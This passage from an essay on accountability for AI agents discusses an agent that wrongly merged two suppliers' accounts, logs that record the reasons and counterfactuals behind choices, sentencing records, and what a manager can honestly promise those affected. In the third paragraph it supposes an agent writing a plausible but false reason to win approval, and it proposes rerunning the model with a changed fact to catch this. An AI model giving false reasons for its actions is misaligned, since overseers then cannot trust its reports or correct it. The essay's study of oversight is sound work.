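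Even a complete list of events may leave out why the agent chose to merge. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, distinguishes oversight that requires a person to understand an agent's work from oversight that only requires them to approve or refuse it, which they can do without understanding anything. Lumbroso is concerned about cases where nobody could find the reasons even if they looked, not about short approvals as such, since a single word can follow careful thought.

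Lumbroso's remedy is to record, for every important choice, what would have led to a different one. A record of the Calder merge might look like this:

- **Options:** merge the entries, leave them separate or ask the manager.
- **Choice:** merge them.
- **Reason:** the names match.
- **Confidence:** high, although the agent did not compare tax numbers.
- **What would change the choice:** evidence that the firms are separate, such as different tax numbers.

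With this, the manager could see within seconds what went wrong, and an outsider would have something to test. An agent can write a plausible reason just to win approval, so Lumbroso proposes running the same model twice more, once with the original task and once with one fact changed. If the changed task gives the firms different tax numbers and the model still merges them, the recorded reason may be false. The model may also just be inconsistent, so a mismatch calls for investigation.

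Lumbroso illustrates the method with his own projects, which he doesn't present as controlled evidence. In one, AI systems built a mobile app for him. He could check whether the app did what he wanted without reading the code. He could also question the systems' reasons for technical choices, but he couldn't verify them himself. The manager could answer for the merge similarly, by explaining what the list was for and getting someone else to check the technical part.

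In the Virginia sentencing system that Lumbroso studied, a ticked box told judges that an alternative punishment was recommended for a low-risk offender. Judges complied with the guidelines whether they followed the recommendation or gave a custodial sentence within the usual range, and they did not have to explain either choice. Lumbroso reports that, at the same risk score, Black defendants received sentences 12–24% longer than white defendants. Researchers could see this pattern across many cases, but a defendant could not find out from the records why a judge had chosen a particular sentence. Lumbroso acknowledges that requiring reasons might not have reduced the disparity, since people can make up reasons for decisions they have already made.

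The manager also has to explain both why the agent merged the firms and why they themselves pressed "Allow". The manager might learn the agent's reason from the log afterwards, but not their own reason for approving the merge. If they approve everything, no record will give them a better explanation.

### When an organisation can answer instead

*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) defines accountability as a relationship with a forum, the people or body to whom someone must answer. The forum must be able to ask for information, discuss it and impose a sanction. The electricians can do very little of this with the manager alone, who may not have access to the logs or permission to send a payment. They can do more with the business, which can get the records, pay the bill and change the agent's settings. If it refuses, they can stop working for it or sue.

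The business also remains answerable if the manager leaves, but it can answer well only if it arranged in advance to get the information it would need. If the software company holds the detailed log and the contract gives its customer no right to see it, the business is in much the same position as the manager. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) argues that any accountability gap around military AI results from deliberate or negligent choices by institutions, not from the technology. That may be too strong as a general rule, since even a well-run organisation can have a failure nobody can explain, but it is a fair criticism of a business that never asked what records its agent keeps.

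Someone still has to speak for the organisation. A letter signed "The Accounts Team" may contain every fact and still leave the electricians feeling that nobody has answered them. Wolf mentions the head of an agency who offers to take the blame for harm that its practices caused. The owner could do something similar here, although the owner can really take on only the duty to answer and put things right. The manager would only need to explain their own part.

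### What the manager can sincerely say

Before anything goes wrong, the manager could tell suppliers, "We use an AI agent to keep our records tidy. If a payment doesn't arrive, call me and I'll find out what happened." This is sincere if the manager can get the log, or knows someone who can, and has time to follow up. They could add "and I'll get you paid" only if the owner has agreed.

After the merge, the manager could write to the supplier: "I asked the agent to remove duplicates and approved a change I didn't understand. It combined your account with another firm's. We have paid you today, and I'm checking the other 13 merges." The manager can vouch for the first sentence from memory but needs the log to confirm the second. The payment depends on the owner. The promise to check the other merges is the easiest to keep because the manager can do that work personally, as long as the software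 shows which suppliers the agent combined.

The manager would offer the electricians less by saying "I take full responsibility for everything the agent does," though it sounds more generous. Saying so can't make the manager deserve blame for a mistake that was nobody's fault. The manager also can't foresee everything the agent might do, and probably couldn't pay for all of it. The sentence is general enough to send after any mistake, and it doesn't commit the manager to doing anything in particular.

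If the log contains only the word "success", the manager shouldn't promise a full explanation. They could still write, "We don't know why the agent combined your accounts. We've stopped it from merging suppliers until we find out."
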